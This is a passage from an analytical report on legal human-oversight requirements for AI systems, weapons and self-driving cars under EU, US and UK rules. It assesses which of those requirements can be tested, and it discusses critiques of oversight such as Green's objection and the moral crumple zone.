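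The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended to July 2026. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable the supervisor to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the article calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
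- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

This list covers every step of an intervention, from noticing a problem to acting on it, but not how much time the supervisor has. A stop button formally meets the last demand even if harm usually occurs before anyone can press it.

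The first demand is hard to meet for an open-world system, because the provider can explain only the limits it knows about. The phrase "unexpected performance" covers novelties, but the supervisor has to recognise them without the provider's help.

The second demand is for awareness, which did not stop clinicians in earlier experiments from following wrong advice. A provider could still argue that a warning and a short course meet this demand.

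What the article requires therefore depends on how strictly "effectively" is read. On a strict reading, a system that nobody can supervise well breaks the law, even if it has the good controls and instructions that would satisfy a lenient reading. The article sets no minimum interception rate that would settle the question.

For systems that identify people at a distance, such as by face recognition, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The second check helps only if the two people make different mistakes. The untrained reviewers in the study by Edakoth and colleagues accepted 21% of the false matches that remain at strict settings. If two such reviewers made unrelated mistakes, both would accept about 4%, but if they made the same mistakes, both would still accept 21%. EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule for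 police, migration, border control and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority is fairly easy to check, for example by asking whether the supervisor may stop the system without a manager's permission. Training records are weaker evidence, since physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on language models still did worse when a model's advice was wrong. The article leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and sets no limit on how many decisions one person may oversee.

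None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for many systems on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect six days earlier. It postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and policing, to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The date for AI in products already covered by EU safety law is 2 August 2028, according to *Article 26* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent did start in December 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

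### Human judgment in US weapons policy

The US military's main rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, as well as less autonomous ones. Designers must ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists the directive's latest update as January 2023. It also quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level of judgment varies with the weapon and the situation.

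The standard doesn't require a human in the loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that a person can assess the surroundings and decide to use a weapon that then operates by itself. That person may have no way to respond to anything new that appears after launch.

The directive partly makes up for this with limits on the machine itself. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, it must break off or ask an operator. This should stop a weapon that strays outside its area, but not one that stays inside it and mistakes an ambulance for a tank.

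Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, unless the deputy secretary waives the review for an urgent military need. One exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that target objects such as missiles to defend bases against sudden or massed attacks. A Patriot battery in automatic mode seems to fit that description. The directive defines operator-supervised weapons as those designed to let operators intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even when the weapon fails. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado could have withheld fire, but had only about a minute to decide. The exemption therefore relies on operators in the kind of emergency where they are least able to supervise the weapon.

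Other parts of the directive are more concrete. The armed services must certify that operators have been trained, test weapons under realistic conditions, and monitor for changes in the surroundings that call for new tests. The monitoring duty is useful in an open world because it makes an organisation, and not just the operator, responsible for detecting changes.

Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the directive for leaving its central phrase as ambiguous as it had been in 2012. A defence bill that a Senate committee approved in June 2026 would make it more specific. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the bill calls for human supervision, a way to intervene or end an attack, fail-safe manual control, adequate monitoring data and records of how the weapon selected its targets. Inspectors could check that a weapon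 has these, but they would still need to test whether operators can use them in time.

### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), by contrast, classes a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A car that needs this supervision fails the test, and its driver remains responsible for the driving.

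When an authorised car drives itself, a person in the driving seat may become a "user-in-charge". According to the UK government's call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, this person must be awake and fit to drive but need not watch the road. They may use the car's built-in screen, which switches off when the car asks them to take over. They are generally not liable for offences arising from how the car drives itself. The "authorised self-driving entity", a company or person, is responsible for keeping the car up to the self-driving standard.

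If the car needs the person to drive, it must issue a "transition demand" that the person can perceive. It must keep driving safely while the person prepares, signal when the time is up, and deal safely with the situation if the person hasn't taken over. The last requirement is the most important for safety, because any practical time limit will be too short for some drivers. In simulators, a few took more than 20 seconds to resume control.

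Once the time is up, the person generally becomes liable for the driving, unless an offence results from the car's failure to cope with a late takeover. The Act also protects someone who takes over in a situation the car created, as long as they then drive as well as could reasonably be expected of a careful and competent driver.

The Act does not make a car's failures easier to predict. If the car misreads a flooded road and issues no demand, the user-in-charge has no legal duty to notice the water. Safety then depends on the car, the company and the government's decision to authorise it for those conditions. The government can suspend or withdraw an authorisation if a car breaks a traffic law or no longer passes the self-driving test, but only after the problem has come to light.

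Most of this scheme is not yet in force. Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* records that the rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026. The Department for Transport said in 2025 that it expected to implement the full Act from the second half of 2027. In its call for evidence, the department was still seeking evidence on whether drivers can safely resume control.

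### Which demands can anyone test?

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that it is hard to define when oversight is effective, or when a supervisor understands a system well enough. The difficulty varies greatly between demands. The table compares the main demands with the steps of an intervention, and its last column gives an assessment based on the experiments described earlier.

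| Demand | Step it supports | Can anyone test it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU: understand limits and detect anomalies | Notice, understand | Only for known failures, by planting errors |
| EU: remain aware of automation bias | Notice, understand | Awareness, yes, but it doesn't show that the person resists the bias |
| EU: interpret output correctly | Understand | Yes, in cases with known answers |
| EU: be able to override the system | Choose a response | The control, yes. Whether people use it when they should, only for known errors |
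| EU: stop the system safely | Act | Yes, including how long it takes |
| EU: assign competent people with authority | All steps | Authority, yes. Competence, only for known kinds of case |
| US: appropriate levels of human judgment | Mainly choose a response | Not until someone defines "appropriate" for the weapon and its use |
| US: break off or ask when outside set limits | None, since the machine acts first | Yes, if the weapon can measure the limit |
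| UK: give a perceptible demand and enough time | Notice, act | Yes, with a wide range of drivers |
| UK: cope if the person doesn't take over | None, since the machine acts | Yes, in foreseen situations |

The demands that are easiest to test concern the machine or the last step, where someone presses a button or takes the wheel. Noticing and understanding are harder to test, and nobody can test them fully in advance for unforeseen failures. A regulator could still require Srivastava's proposed planted-error test, which would at least identify supervisors who can't catch even familiar errors.

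### Green's objection

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and argued that they rest on an untested assumption that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes. Most evidence suggests that people do this badly. Such policies also make flawed algorithms seem acceptable. An agency can answer criticism by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and both the agency and the algorithm's vendor can avoid blame.

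This could increase harm. Suppose an agency will tolerate 10 harmful decisions in every 100,000. It assumes that its staff will catch 90% of errors, so it buys a system that makes 100 harmful errors in the same number of decisions. If the staff catch only a third, about 67 harmful decisions get through. If the agency hadn't counted on its staff to catch errors, it would have had to reject the system.

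Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review both democratically before the agency could use the algorithm.

The survey shows the assumptions behind policies, but not how many harmful systems agencies would have rejected without the promise of oversight. People can also supervise well, as the good results of radiologists working with AI in the MASAI trial suggest. These points limit Green's diagnosis more than the remedy, because an agency whose supervisors do well should be able to show it. But the testing it requires takes time, and if the existing human process is worse than the algorithm, the delay harms people.

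### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a machine's human operator can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France 447, where public accounts stressed the operators' errors more than the design of the systems they had to use.

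The Tempe crash only partly fits the idea. Although prosecutors charged the safety driver and not Uber, a phone had distracted the driver. Someone can be partly to blame and still carry blame that belongs to others, so it is better to ask how much control each party had than to look for one culprit.

Oversight rules can create a crumple zone if they give a person responsibility without the means to exercise it. Article 26 reduces that risk by requiring the deployer to assign suitable people and support them. The UK Act goes further by relieving the person of the duty to watch and of most liability for how the car drives. Some risk remains at the handover, because a person who is slow to understand the road ahead can become liable as soon as the transition period ends.

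### Reasons for oversight besides safety

Defenders of oversight can reply that, besides catching errors, it has purposes that don't depend on catching every one. Oversight can make someone answerable for a decision (accountability), let the people affected challenge it (contestability), and ensure that a human being considers their case (dignity).

Suppose an AI system wrongly refuses someone a benefit because it has confused them with another person of the same name. An official who approves hundreds of refusals a day may well miss the error, but the applicant notices at once and can appeal to an official with the power to reverse the decision. An appeal therefore helps with the hardest part of supervision, because the person harmed reports the error and supplies the missing evidence. It can work even for an error that no designer foresaw.

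For this to work, people have to know that a system was involved. Article 26 will require deployers to tell people when certain high-risk systems make or assist in decisions about them, and to keep the system logs they control for at least six months. EU data protection law already gives people a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions and a right to contest the outcome.

Dignity is a more contested reason. Many people object to a machine deciding whom to kill, even if it would make fewer mistakes than a soldier. The US government rejects a general requirement for human control over weapons. At international talks in March 2026, its delegation proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. Someone who believes only a person may decide to take a life will probably find this wording too weak,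 because a commander can exercise care and still leave the choice of target to the weapon.

These purposes can justify involving a person who adds little safety. But that person still needs real authority and enough time, since an official who signs every refusal unread doesn't consider anyone's case. Involving a person for these purposes also can't replace prevention when harm is immediate and permanent, because a pedestrian in the path of a car can't appeal the way a benefit claimant can.
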